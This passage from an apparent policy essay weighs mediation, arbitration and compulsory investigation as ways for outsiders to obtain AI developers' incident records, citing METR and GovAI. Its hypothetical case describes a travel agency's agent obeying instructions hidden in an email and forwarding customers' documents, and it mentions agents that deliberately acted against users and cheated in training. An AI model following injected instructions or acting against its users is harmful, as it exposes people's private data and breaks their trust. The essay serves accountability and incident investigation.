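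Suppose that a developer would lose $3 million in secrets and staff time by releasing its full logs, and that letting an outsider read them under supervision would cost it $500,000. If the outsider has no legal claim and nobody else will care about a refusal, refusing costs the developer nothing, so a mediator has little to persuade it with. But if the outsider has a 40% chance of winning a court order for the full logs, and fighting the case would cost the developer $1 million, refusing would cost it $2.2 million on average, compared with $500,000 for supervised reading.

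However, refusing to share records can hurt a company even where no law applies. OpenAI wanted outside investigators to assess its models' behaviour after the Hugging Face attack, and an assessment full of complaints about missing data would have been of little use to it. METR's team could therefore get more records by pointing out gaps, whereas Representative Greg Casar and his colleagues had nothing comparable to offer or withhold.

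A mediator might have improved even the METR investigation by making awkward requests to OpenAI for the team, so that it did not have to risk its relationship with the company. The mediator could also have read the passage on how OpenAI trained its internal model and suggested wording that explained the model's purpose without revealing the training method.

But a mediator who specialised in these disputes would, like the evaluators, depend on a handful of frontier developers for future work, especially if the developers paid, as platforms do under the DSA. Mediation is also usually confidential, so if an outsider accepted a narrow scope under pressure, readers of the resulting report would see only that a neutral person had approved the terms. The parties could prevent this by agreeing at the start to publish what the outsider asked for and what the developer refused.

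When an outsider has no legal right to see a developer's records, mediation seems best suited to disagreements about the form of access, such as dates, redactions or who may read a file, where the developer already wants some outsider to see the records. It is unlikely to persuade a developer that wants nobody to see them, and it could make things worse if the logs expire during the talks. The outsider should insist that the developer preserve the evidence before the talks begin.

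### Compulsory investigation

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends mandatory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. According to the brief, the voluntary investigation of the Hugging Face attack produced useful lessons, but its limited scope left important questions unanswered. The EU's reporting rules don't require an outside investigation.

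GovAI makes six other recommendations, several of which an investigator would depend on:

- Developers should have to report near misses.
- The rules should cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
- There should be more reliable ways to tell whose agent was responsible.
- The rules should specify which data developers must preserve.
- Governments should try out safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports.
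- Developers should have to plan how they will fix failures, with follow-up checks, and other companies should learn the lessons.

Preserving evidence matters most to an investigator. OpenAI lost about 10% of the logs of its agents' activity around the Hugging Face attack, and no legal power can recover records that don't exist. The duty to preserve evidence should cover models as well as logs, because investigators need to be able to run the model involved, and METR's team could not.

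METR has set out the access that a thorough investigation needs. According to The Decoder, investigators should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce its behaviour in similar situations. They should have complete transcripts, or the agents' working environments, and be able to interview staff. They should be able to use an AI model to search the training data for similar behaviour, which could show how often an agent had cheated during training without being corrected. The data could stay on the developer's computers while the investigators received the counts and examples.

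METR would also like investigators to be able to remove part of the training data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour disappears. This is the most direct test of a suspected cause, but fully retraining a frontier model would be extremely expensive. Investigators could probably learn a good deal by repeating only the final stages or by using a smaller model, though a smaller model might not behave the same way.

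An investigation on this scale could take weeks or months, so a law would have to limit which incidents qualify. METR's May 2026 risk report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. One team spending two months on each would need more than seven years. METR suggests that narrower first investigations could establish basic facts quickly. A sensible law might require a short review of many incidents and a full investigation of a few, including some near misses.

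Compulsion can also make employees less candid. Employees who talk freely to an invited investigator may bring a lawyer to an official interview, and in the United States they can refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them. A safe harbour for employees would reduce this problem, as would keeping investigators separate from the officials who impose fines, as in aviation.

People who could do the work are also scarce. A new investigative agency would have to recruit from the same small pool as the developers and evaluators, or hire evaluators such as METR. Hiring evaluators might be better at first, if the government chose the evaluator and set the scope. METR would then have the access it has asked for, and the developer could not punish it for a harsh report by refusing to invite it back.

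These objections affect how to design compulsory investigations more than whether to have them. Voluntary access has produced good evidence about what agents did, but developers have decided which questions to leave out. A legal duty to provide access would let investigators pursue those questions. It would also help mediation, since developers have a reason to agree on reasonable terms if they know an investigator can demand their records.

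### A hypothetical request, step by step

In the hypothetical case from the start, a travel agency's AI agent obeyed instructions hidden in an email and forwarded customers' documents, including a traveller's passport. Suppose the agency notices within a week, while the developer still has the logs. The agency asks the developer for the transcript, the change log for the model version that went live on the morning of the leak, and records of similar leaks at other customers. The developer replies with a one-page summary, in which it blames the agency for giving the agent access to too many files.

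The agency and the developer agree to try mediation for 30 days. The developer promises to preserve the logs and both versions of the model, and neither side may later use what the other says in the talks. The mediator then meets each of them privately. The agency says it must know the cause before it can safely turn the agent back on. The developer worries that the transcript reveals how its email filter works. It also admits that the new version has leaked documents at three other customers, and forbids the mediator to tell the agency.

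The mediator now knows one of the facts the agency most needs but can't disclose it. The mediator can only urge the developer to share it, and the developer refuses. But the developer and the agency do agree on the transcript. The developer replaces each detail of the filter with a label, and an expert both sides trust compares the result with the original to confirm that nothing else is missing. The agency learns that the agent noticed the instructions were odd and followed them anyway, but it still doesn't know whether the old version would have done the same.

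The agency's contract requires unresolved disputes to go to arbitration. The agency again requests records of similar leaks, which it can do because it first asked for them before the mediation. The arbitrator orders the developer to produce the change log and those records, with the other customers' names removed, and the agency learns of the three leaks.

The arbitrator also appoints an expert to test both versions, which is possible only because the developer had promised to keep the old one. The expert sends the same email to each version 200 times, using the agency's settings. The old version forwards documents four times (2%) and the new one 31 times (15.5%). Chance would almost never produce so large a difference. When the expert limits the agent to one customer's folder, the new version leaks about as often but sends only that customer's files. The arbitrator decides that the update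 made a leak much more likely and the agency's settings made it more damaging, and divides the costs between the developer and the agency.

The decision binds only the agency and the developer. Arbitration is usually private, so other developers would not hear about the flaw. The traveller is not a party to the contract, and would have to sue and ask the court for the same records under a protective order. The three other customers might never learn that the update was to blame. A regulator with the necessary powers could order the developer to search all its customers' logs for similar emails, and so find people whose documents had leaked unnoticed.
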